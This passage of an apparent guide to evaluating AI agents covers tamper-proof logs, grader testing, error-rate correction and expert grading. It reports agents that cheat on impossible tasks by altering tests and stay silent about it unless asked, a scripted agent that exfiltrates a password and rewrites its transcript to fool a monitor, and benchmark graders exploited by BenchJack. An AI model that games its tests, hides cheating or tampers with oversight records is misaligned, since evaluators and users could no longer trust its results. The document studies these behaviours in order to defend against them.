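The study collected 55 cheats, most of them by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks under the basic instructions. An LLM judge caught all 55, while the fixed rules caught 27. Each wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Ghosh expected the record to reveal cheats that the judge missed, but reports that it didn't. The rules check for specific signs, such as an altered test file, whereas the judge could work out what code was for.

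The judge's task was easy, however, because the agents admitted the cheat in all 55 cases when Ghosh asked them for a final report. The judge did just as well from that report alone. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. In Advani's study, by contrast, the judges misled by confident wording were reading false claims of success. Ghosh's judge, Sonnet 5.5, was also from the same family as the agents it judged.

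The record showed that in three runs Sonnet altered a test, ran it and then restored the original. The final files could not show this. They were consistent with Ghosh's initial claim that no cheating agent edited a test, but the claim was false for at least one run.

#### When the agent can edit the transcript

In many real systems, the transcript is on the machine where the agent works, where the agent may be able to alter it. Ghosh demonstrated this danger with scripted agents, which follow fixed steps and involve no model. One of them sent a planted password out of the sandbox, then rewrote its own transcript to hide two tool calls. The rewritten transcript misled a simple keyword program standing in for the judge, but the program caught the agent when it checked the host's copy. Keeping that copy out of the agent's reach was enough for this, and the signature protects against later changes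 by someone else. When Ghosh deleted the hidden calls from the signed record, verification failed.

Scripts show that such an attack would work, but they don't measure how often a model would try it. Sonnet did 40 tasks in the same environment and never altered its transcript, so its true rate of tampering there is probably below 8.8 per cent. However, it never opened the folder that held the transcript, so the result is only weak evidence of what it would do if it noticed the opportunity.

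Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the protected record and that fixed rules cannot replace the judge. This fits the evidence, although the tasks were small and all the models came from one company. The record should also contain the agent's exact instructions, because scores obtained with different instructions may not be comparable. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded." to the instructions, Sonnet's cheats on 60 tasks fell from 22 to 6.

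### Correcting a record

Suppose the evaluator discovers that some of the hidden labels were wrong, and that the first complaints program got 846 messages right, not 840. She should leave the old entry unchanged and add a new one with the corrected count, the new version of the labels, the reason, the date, her name and the hash of the entry it replaces. If she overwrote the old score and rebuilt the chain, nobody could tell her honest correction from tampering.

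Inspect lets a team regrade a run without overwriting the earlier log. An example in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* regrades a finished run with each of four models, using the "append" setting, and writes each result to a separate file. The page also describes functions for editing scores, so the evaluator has to decide that her team will add new versions and keep the old log.

A change to the grader can also make old verdicts unreliable before anyone has regraded the work. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that converse with users, attaches a fingerprint of the grading procedure and the task's image to each verdict on whether a task is fit for use. The verdict becomes "stale" if either no longer matches. The same label would suit verdicts on agents.

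Researchers are most tempted to make a correction when it changes the conclusion. Before the 40 runs with the editable transcript, Ghosh had registered a rule that a larger study would follow if the agent tampered with the record in at least one run or falsely claimed success in at least three. The scoring program found no tampering and two false claims, so the larger study would not follow. Ghosh then discovered two faults in the program. The fixed program found five false claims, all of which the agent had corrected before finishing, and this was enough for the larger study to go ahead. The paper reports "stop" as the result and the new scores as a later analysis, and it explains the faults, so a reader who disagrees can argue for going ahead.

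The law sometimes requires an evaluator to delete a customer's data from a log whose entries must never change. Kodathala's log encrypts this data and can erase it without deleting the entry, so the chain stays intact. The evaluator should record the erasure, which may leave too little evidence to re-examine the verdict.

### Fixing the rules before the run

An evaluator who has seen the results can usually find a reasonable-sounding rule that improves them. Dai and colleagues give an example from their own work. Their comparison script needs a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds to its log. With the exemptions they had listed beforehand, the script raised 37 false alarms on 115 unaltered logs. After they read the logs and added more exemptions, it raised one. Even if all the new exemptions are justified, one in 115 is not a fair estimate of how the script would do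 on logs nobody has read. They therefore finalized the list before the next 84 runs. The script raised no false alarms on those runs, and only that result is convincing.

The evaluator should fix in advance the condition for passing, the versions of the reference and the grader, the number of runs, the grounds for replacing a run, and how to treat undecided runs. Software can enforce much of this. Truthgate will not start a paid run if the rules, the code or the instructions differ from the registered hashes. *Relic* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, will not start without the hashes of the evaluator and the test plan, and it copies the code into a frozen folder.

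Other people also need evidence that the rules were written before the run. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, had registered its decision rule in a private code repository, and acknowledges that readers have only the authors' word for the date until a neutral archive holds a copy. Depositing a hash of the rules with a public timestamp service before the run proves that they existed by then without revealing them. If the file is short enough to guess, such as a single hidden answer, the evaluator should add a long random string before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could try possible answers until one produced the published hash.

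The program that applies the registered rules may differ from them. This happened in *Layered Mutability*, though the registered rule and the program's rule led to the same decision. The study treats the registered rule as binding, which is the right policy because a mistake in the program could otherwise change the standard unnoticed.

Fixing the number of runs in advance makes selective reporting easier to detect. K-Veritas records every run started under it, including those that failed or stopped early, and its report gives the total beside the number kept. If the evaluator registered 100 runs and the chain contains 97, she has to explain the missing three. K-Veritas can't detect runs made without it.

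## Testing the grading and measuring its errors

A signed verdict can still be wrong, so an evaluator has to test a grader before relying on it and then measure how often it makes mistakes on real work.

### Five trials before use

To test a grader, the evaluator gives it submissions whose quality she already knows. The example in the table is the refund for order 4471, which should result in one new payment of $245 to the original card.

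| Trial submission | Example | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known correct solution | One refund of $245 to the original card | Pass | The task is impossible, the reference is wrong or the equipment is faulty |
| An untouched task | The ledger as it was before the run | Fail | An agent can pass by doing nothing |
| A plausible wrong solution | A refund of $24.50, or two refunds of $245 | Fail | The checks are too weak |
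| A different correct solution | The right refund, with an unexpected wording in the "reason" field | Pass | The checks demand one particular way of doing the task |
| An attempt to interfere, without doing the task | A run that tries to change the evidence or the verdict | Fail | The agent can influence its own grade |

The evaluator needs to test the grader on both correct and incorrect solutions. A grader that passes everything would be right about the two correct solutions, and one that fails everything would be right about the three incorrect ones.

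Zhu and colleagues recommend writing the known correct solution as a program that solves each task under the same restrictions as the agents. They cite a finding that the websites in WebArena limited how many requests an agent could make, which prevented agents from completing some tasks. A solution that bypassed the websites would not have revealed this. The evaluator should also run the solution several times, because some tests randomly pass or fail the same code.

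Plausible wrong solutions take the most work to prepare. One way to make them is to break one requirement at a time in a correct solution. Another is to collect failed attempts from early runs, which resemble the work to be graded later. If the outcome is a written answer, the trials should include one answer that puts "not" before the right words and one that lists every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in how WebArena matched text inflated agents' performance by 5.2 per cent. They also cite a study in which agents passed 5.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. Loose tests also caused most of the false passes in the attacks on SplitBench.

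People who haven't seen the reference solution should write the alternative correct solutions, since anyone who has seen it will tend to imitate it. Zhu and colleagues mention an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3 per cent.

The person or model that attacks the grader should know how it works, because a failed attack by someone who doesn't is weak evidence that the grader is secure. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could use such an attack to score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of the jobs.

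After repairing a fault, the evaluator should repeat all five trials, because a stricter check may now reject a correct solution. Shao and colleagues also recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, the agents, the harness or the scoring changes. A stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed, even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

### What audits of existing benchmarks found

Many well-known benchmarks would fail the interference trial. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark's grading. The agent works out how the benchmark produces its scores, lists the weaknesses, and writes a program to get the highest score without doing the tasks. The program must go through the official grading procedure and may use only the information and actions available to an agent under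 test.

BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and scored below 90 per cent on the tenth, AgentBench. It also reported 219 flaws, but that count is a poor measure of how vulnerable the benchmarks are. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so one failure to separate the agent from the grader can do more damage than dozens of faulty tasks. Some flaws also can't be exploited on their own. The near-perfect scores are stronger evidence of vulnerability, since anyone can run the attack and see the result.

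Repairs worked less well than they first appeared to. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, and the original attacks then almost always failed. But when BenchJack attacked again, it found new exploits, and only four of the patches had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to design flaws that a patch can't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

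The four benchmarks with sounder designs (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) went through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of vulnerable tasks fell below 10 per cent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a stronger attacker might still find vulnerabilities. A patched grader also has to pass correct work, because one that failed everything would be impossible to exploit but useless.

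Shao and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks. In 24 of them, an agent could have scored well without the ability that the task was supposed to measure. The study assigns each task one main cause:

- In 11 tasks the scoring procedure was at fault. Some speed tests, for example, measured a program on the same inputs again and again.
- In eight, the agent could read information that it should not have had, such as the labels of the test data.
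- In four, the answer was already public.
- In one, the task gave away the structure of the reference solution.

The study separates three questions: whether a shortcut existed, whether the agent used it, and whether the score was too high as a result. The distinction matters because agents solved several of the 24 tasks honestly. In one, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables. It could have read the expected results, but it wrote a genuine program without looking at them. In another, the agent had to search for the smallest possible network for sorting 16 numbers. It submitted a published one and received full marks. The study's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7 per cent of AutoLab tasks. This figure counts every task with a shortcut, whether or not an agent took it, so it does not mean that agents cheated on two thirds of the tasks.

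For the same reason, an exploitable grader doesn't show that anyone got a published score by exploiting it. BenchJack was built to attack benchmarks, and an agent that is only trying to do the tasks may never find the same weakness. To show that a particular score is inflated, someone has to examine the runs behind it. Sometimes this reveals a problem, as it did in CAISI's own records. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, which had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the original fixes.

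An evaluator can measure the effect as she would for a leaked answer, by repeating the task without the shortcut. Shao and colleagues define the inflation as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended),

where both scores come from the same task and only the first was obtained with the shortcut. In the five cases for which they had a suitable comparison, G lay between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are serious distortions, but five selected cases don't show how large the effect usually is.

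### Auditing passes as well as fails

The trials show which errors a grader can make but not how often it makes them in practice, because the mistakes an evaluator invents may be more or less common in real agents' work than in the trials. To measure the error rate, she has to draw a random sample of the grader's real verdicts and have someone determine the correct verdict for each by a more careful method.

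Suppose a grader has passed 120 of 200 runs and failed the other 80. Auditors examine 50 of the passes and find that 5 (10 per cent) are wrong. They also examine 40 of the fails and find that 2 (5 per cent) are wrong. Applying the first percentage to all the passes and the second to all the fails gives the following estimate.

| | Grader passed | Grader failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work was correct | 108 | 4 | 112 |
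| Work was incorrect | 12 | 76 | 88 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The corrected success rate is (108 + 4)/200, or 56 per cent, compared with an uncorrected 60 per cent. Checking only the passes would have given an estimate of 54 per cent, and checking only the fails would have given 62 per cent. An evaluator who is free to audit only one group can therefore choose the direction of the correction, because auditing passes can only lower the score and auditing fails can only raise it.

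Errors in opposite directions can also offset each other in an overall rate, which makes them harder to see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to measure how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but these shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. A grader like this may be good enough for comparing averages but too unreliable for deciding whether a particular customer got her refund.

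The same study reports that its labeling form showed people the judge's verdict, which probably pulled their labels toward it. Auditors shouldn't see the grader's verdict, and preferably shouldn't know which agent did the work.

With a sample of this size, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate in these 200 runs is about 52 to 60 per cent. The interval for the agent's success rate on similar tasks is wider, about 48 to 64 per cent, because results would also vary from one set of 200 runs to another.

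An audit that finds no errors does not rule them out. By the 3/n rule for auditing a reference, if an audit of 50 passes finds no false ones, up to about 6 per cent of all passes could still be false. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take an audit of about 300 passes with no errors found.

Random samples are especially poor at finding rare cheating. If an agent cheated in 1 per cent of its passes, a random sample of 50 passes would include none of these about 60 per cent of the time. CAISI warns that spot checks may not be enough, and suggests using language models to search all the transcripts. The evaluator can fail any cheating run that such a search finds, but must keep these runs out of the random sample. CAISI also encourages evaluators to describe their review methods when they report results.

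### Correcting a score for known errors

Auditing every agent's runs is expensive. If the evaluator already knows the grader's error rates from earlier work, she can estimate the true success rate from a new score alone. She needs two quantities:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of correct work that the grader passes.
- *Specificity* is the share of incorrect work that the grader fails.

In the table above, sensitivity is 108/112, or 96 per cent, and specificity is 76/88, or 86 per cent. The share of passes that are false, 10 per cent here, depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the grader, so subtracting it from 100 per cent does not give the specificity. If an agent succeeded on only 20 per cent of its tasks, about 36 per cent of the passes from this same grader would be false, because there would be more incorrect work to pass by mistake.

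Let θ be the true success rate and p the observed one. The grader passes correct work, which makes up θ × sensitivity of all runs, and some incorrect work, which makes up (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Together these are the observed passes:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

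θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also produce both false positives and false negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, but it applies equally to graders that are ordinary programs. With the figures from the audit, it gives 56 per cent again, as it should.

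Specificity can make a large difference. Suppose sensitivity is 0.95 and the observed rate is 60 per cent.

| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 / 0.90 | 61% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 46% |

In the first row, the false passes and false fails nearly cancel. In the second, the grader passes 30 per cent of incorrect work, so even an agent that never succeeded would score 30 per cent. The correction can also raise a score. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. Its raw scores are too high for agents with a true success rate below 75 per cent and too low for those above it, so they understate the differences between agents.

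The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Let q₁ be the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, measured on m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect pieces of work, and let n be the number of runs scored. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With 200 runs and 100 labelled pieces of each kind, the 46 per cent in the table has a 95 per cent interval of about 33 to 59 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten pieces of each kind first, then choosing the remaining pieces to narrow the interval as much as possible. For an agent that usually fails, this tends to mean labelling more incorrect work, because (1 − θ)² is large.

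The correction is not worth using when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The grader then hardly distinguishes correct from incorrect work, and the denominator is so close to zero that small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result.

#### Recent uses

The formula works for any count made with an imperfect test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study used the formula to correct its results, included the uncertainty in both figures, and stated its main assumption, that each error rate is the same for all the pairs.

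Shao and colleagues did not correct their results for their detector's errors, but they published enough data to attempt it. The detector flagged 67 per cent of 494 successful runs on a science benchmark as having a misleading score, mostly because the agent had copied its answer from a source. Among runs that people had labelled by hand, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. Correcting for these errors raises the share of misleading scores from 67 to about 84 per cent. The interval is wide, from about 63 to 100 per cent, because the sample had only 12 genuine solutions, so the calculation mainly supports their remark that the count may be too low.

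Two other studies show the correction failing. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one catalogue from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) used an LLM judge to look for defects in the conversations of commercial agents that handle transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23. With no reported defects, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity, so those defects could be found only by looking at the conversations themselves.

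### Why one correction cannot serve every agent

The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates for every agent. This assumption fails if some agents exploit the grader more than others, because the grader then passes a larger share of their incorrect work, so its specificity is lower for them. In the following example, the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B, which exploits the grader |
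|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Specificity for this agent's work | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Observed rate | 41% | 56% |
| Rate corrected with specificity 0.95 | 40% | 57% |

The two agents are equally good, but their raw scores differ by 15 percentage points. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on agent A increases the difference to 17 points, so the comparison is less accurate even though it looks more rigorous.

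*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. The study compared the language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. But the LLM judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma, compared with 1.38 for Qwen.

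| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

With the shared correction, the better model appeared to be 33 points behind, and the interval excluded any lead. Separate corrections avoided this error but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

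PPI++ instead starts from the share of correct work in an audited sample of the agent's own runs. It adjusts this figure according to whether the grader passes a larger or smaller share of the agent's other runs than of the audited ones. If the grader is poor, the adjustment is small and the estimate depends almost entirely on the audit. In this case PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead.

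Lee and colleagues argue that a correction can be reused when the proportion of correct answers changes, provided the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler shows, without disputing the mathematics, that this condition can fail even between two ordinary models that aren't trying to exploit anything. We have even less reason to expect it to hold between an agent that tampers with its grading and one that doesn't.

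A shared correction can be unsafe even when it passes Fiedler's own warning test. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the judge's quality differed between them by an amount small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

An evaluator who wants to compare agents should audit a sample of each agent's passes and fails. If she can't, she should at least publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the number of labelled cases used to estimate them, and which agent's work those cases came from. When two agents score within a few points of each other, it is usually better not to claim that either is ahead.

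### Publishing the rule for cheating runs

An evaluator who knows exactly which runs involved cheating still has to decide how to count them. METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June showed how much this decision can matter. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

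| How the cheating runs count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judges that the model is not far ahead of its competitors.

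Counting cheating as failure is the best default for someone who wants to know whether the agent will do the task as intended. It may underestimate the model's capability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. But any cheating that METR missed still counts as a success, which would make the figure of 11.3 hours too high. METR also thinks the instructions given to the model can affect how often it cheats.

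Leaving the runs out can distort a score, just as dropping crashed runs can. Here it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the runs as successes changes the measurement to how often the model can get a pass by any means.

If METR had published only one of these numbers without its rule, a reader could have compared it with another model's score under a different rule and drawn the wrong conclusion. Evaluators should therefore publish the score with the rule, the number of runs the rule affected, and the results under alternative rules if they differ much. They should also disclose who could influence the report. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

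## Grading work that no program can fully check

No record shows whether a report is convincing, a package design suits its brand or a piece of advice is sound, the way the ledger shows whether a customer got her $245. But a program can still check much of this work, and separating out those parts leaves a smaller, clearer question for the people judging the rest.

### Dividing the work

Suppose the shop asks an agent why returns rose last quarter and whether to change its courier. The agent delivers a report with figures, sources and a recommendation. Before the run, the evaluator can divide the request like this.

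| Requirement | How to check it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The file opens and has at most ten pages | Open it and count | A program |
| The number of returns is right | Count them again in the order database | A program |
| The recommended courier is within the budget | Compare its quote with the limit | A program |
| Each source supports the sentence that cites it | Read the passage beside the sentence | A person or an LLM judge, yes or no |
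| The explanation follows from the evidence | Mark it against a written scheme | Experts |
| The recommendation is sensible | Mark it against a written scheme | Experts |

Checking a citation takes judgment, but two readers will usually agree because the question is narrow and the evidence is available. It is worth turning as much of the judged part as possible into questions like this. Some of it will always need broader judgment, because a report can have correct figures and sound citations and still miss the obvious cause.

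The evaluator should then publish two results, for example "13 of 14 figures correct, all citations supported" and "experts' marks 2 and 3 out of 5". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, a collection of 233 agent tasks, instead combine the two on their mixed tasks. If a is the score from the automatic checks, j the judge's score and w a weight between 0 and 1, the task score is

s = w·a + (1 − w)·j.

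The evaluator fixes the weight w when building the task, so nobody can adjust it later to favour a model. But with w = 0.5, a report with perfect figures and poor advice (a = 1, j = 0.4) gets the same score, 0.7, as one with fine advice based on wrong figures (a = 0.4, j = 1). A shop owner who wants to know which report she has can't tell from the combined score. If some checks are essential, the evaluator can also decide beforehand that a report fails if it fails any of them, however well it is written.

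### A design that opens but breaks the brief

Pan and Wang (2026), in *DRAFT-Bench*, applied a similar division to graphic design. They gave 35 design briefs, some of them in several versions, to two systems: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. They distinguish three layers of evidence:

- *Structural* evidence covers whether the files exist, open, and have the right number, size and format.
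- *Semantic* evidence covers whether the agent made the requested change and left the approved parts alone.
- *Handoff* evidence covers whether the client received a final product, a draft or a question.

The results for the 32 core tasks show why the layers need separate scores.

| | Codex with Astra | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 32 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| Full structural marks | 32 of 32 | 28 of 28 |
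| At least one violation of the brief, on the 28 tasks both finished | 11 | 5 |

Judged on the structural marks alone, every finished design would have looked perfect. The violations are less certain, because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged them and no expert has confirmed them. The comparison between systems is weaker still, because Claude Code had no image generator and the last row omits the four tasks on which it ran out of time.

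One task shows how the judge could distort these counts. The brief called for six launch images once the client had chosen a direction, and both systems received the same message announcing the choice. Astra revised a single board, and the judge ruled that the six images weren't due yet because the client was still choosing. Claude exported six images, one marked provisional, and the judge flagged the set as a violation. Pan and Wang leave open which reading of the brief was right, but the judge should have applied the same reading to both systems.

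In another task, neither system produced the revised image the client had asked for. Both said so and asked the client for a decision. A program can check whether the file is missing, but an expert has to judge whether a professional would have stopped to ask, so a grader should record the two findings separately instead of entering a single "fail".

### Answers that the agent never checked

An agent asked to look something up can give a plausible answer without having found it. In one run from *EVIDENT*, the benchmark that judges web agents from screenshots, the agent had to find out what the medical site WebMD says about burnout. It reached loosely related search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and then confidently described WebMD's position, which had never appeared on its screen.

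The benchmark has 220 tasks, each with a list of facts the agent must see before it can justify an answer. For each task, let s be 1 if the answer appears to do what the user asked, e be 1 if the agent saw the required facts, and g be 1 if those facts support the answer's main claims. Each is otherwise 0. The grounded success rate is the average of s·e·g. For Gemini, the strongest agent, the rate falls as the requirements accumulate:

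| Requirement | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The answer appears successful | 83.2% |
| The agent also saw the required facts | 70.5% |
| Those facts also support the main claims | 48.6% |

The stricter measure also narrows Gemini's lead over OpenAI's agent on the English tasks, from 17 percentage points in apparent success to 4 in grounded success.

An answer without support can still be true, so it would be wrong to call 35 per cent of Gemini's answers false successes. The lower figure measures how often the user had good reason to rely on the answer. It is the more useful figure for a price or an opening time, which may have changed since the model was trained.

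The grades depend on the lists of required facts, and an author who required too much could make any agent look careless. Two people therefore wrote new lists for 50 tasks without seeing the originals, and their lists matched on 48. Three people also reviewed 27 Gemini runs in which, according to the judge, the agent had answered without seeing the required facts. All three agreed with the judge on 25 of them. This is good evidence that the judge rarely flagged runs wrongly, but the review covered only flagged runs, so it can't reveal the ones the judge missed.

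### How experts should grade

Experts have to mark whatever remains after the narrower checks. A sound procedure has five steps.

1. Write the marking scheme before the run, with an example of work that deserves each mark.
2. Remove names, logos and anything else that identifies the system, and put all the submissions in one format. Mixing in some work by people helps, because the graders then can't assume that a machine wrote everything.
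3. Have two experts mark every piece, criterion by criterion, without seeing each other's marks.
4. Calculate how well they agree, and publish the figure.
5. Send disagreements to a third expert, who reads both sets of reasons and decides. Keep the original marks.

Graders may still recognise a system by its style. The evaluator can ask them to guess who produced each piece of work, and can then report how often they guessed correctly.

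Plain percentages make agreement look better than it is. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of pieces on which the graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders each accept 80 of 100 reports and agree on 80. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent, so κ is only 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. The evaluator should calculate it before the third expert rules, since afterwards there are no disagreements left to count.

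Even experienced reviewers may not do better than that. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepted 25 papers in 100, the other committee would have rejected 12 or 13 of those 25, and κ would be about 0.33. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an agent does good research, especially if its developer submitted many papers and reports only the accepted ones.

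In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of expert grading. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

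The agents had done the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results, so a grader who only re-ran that code would have had little to object to. The authors objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that didn't follow from it. (Both papers also broke the nine-page limit, which a program could have caught.)

These authors knew their subject unusually well, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The marks were so low that bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections. The agents' own reviewing program, which had no previous answer of its own, never accepted a draft either.

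The study carefully describes how two projects went wrong, but two cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If p is an agent's chance of producing an acceptable paper, it fails twice in a row with probability (1 − p)², which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches 78 per cent. The two questions also weren't a random sample of research, and newer models have since appeared. According to the researchers' own analysis, a further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

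### When an LLM judge may decide

Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators will want a language model to do some of the judging. It can reasonably give the verdict if three conditions hold:

- It sees evidence that the agent could not alter.
- Someone has measured its error rate on cases with known outcomes, including both good and bad work.
- Disputed cases go to people.

Pan and Wang describe a simple test of the evidence given to a judge. They kept an agent's notes reporting success, but deleted its designs in one case and restored the unedited original in the other. A judge that saw the notes gave 5 out of 5 both times. A replacement that saw only the images and independently collected facts about the files gave 0 and 1. Two cases don't establish an error rate, but any evaluator can repeat this test in an afternoon, and a judge that fails it shouldn't be used for grading.

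The known cases must include good work, because a judge that rejects everything would get every bad piece of work right. The AI reviewers used by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the same faults as the experts, but both papers they reviewed were poor, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any research. One outside reviewing tool was lenient enough to recommend accepting early drafts.

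Liu and colleagues had a second model review suspicious positive scores, and it cancelled 143 of them across 9,218 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Typically, the cancelled scores had given points for an empty answer or for a run that lacked a required file. The 1.6 per cent is not the judge's error rate, because the total includes runs that no judge scored, and the review covered only scores that met certain warning rules and did not check for good work that had received a low mark.

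An error rate also applies to only one judge with one set of instructions. When Pan and Wang replaced the marking rules for a written ranking task, the scores of two unchanged submissions rose from 16 and 68 points to 100 each. The judge gave another of their submissions 59 when the pair was shown in one order and 89 when the order was reversed. A gap like that is a good reason to call a case disputed, and so is a disagreement between two judges or between a judge and a program. In one such case, the judge called an image unchanged although 6.5 per cent of its pixels differed. People should also see a random sample of the undisputed cases, since a judge can be confidently and consistently wrong.

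These conditions help explain why Advani's judges barely beat guessing while Ghosh's judge in Truthgate caught all 55 cheats.

| | Advani's judges | Ghosh's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent complete the customer's task? | Did the agent fit its code to a faulty test? |
| What the judge saw | A conversation with tool calls | The agent's code and actions, and its final report |
| Where the answer lay | In a database the judge couldn't query | In the code, and in the report |
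| What the agent said | Often that it had succeeded | In every case of cheating, that it had cheated |

The answer was stated in the text that Ghosh's judge read, but Advani's judges had to infer it. The judges' age may also matter. Advani's were much older models, and one of them did no better when it had the list of expected actions. Nobody has tried the same judge on both sets of runs, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

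In *EVIDENT*, the judge agreed with people much more often when it extracted the relevant facts from the screenshots before comparing them with the answer. Agreement was then 89 to 97 per cent, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58 to 72 per cent when the same model read the images directly. Across 126 runs, the judge that extracted the facts first agreed with people 91 per cent of the time, with a κ of 0.86. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned visual evidence, so cases that depend on it are the ones to send to a person.

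### Outcomes that arrive later

Later events can sometimes help grade the work. If the shop changes its courier, next year's returns will give some evidence of whether the advice was good. For code, the usual signs are whether colleagues *merge* a change (accept it into the product) and whether they later *revert* it (take it out again).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked both at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes (pull requests) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The share that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share than before.

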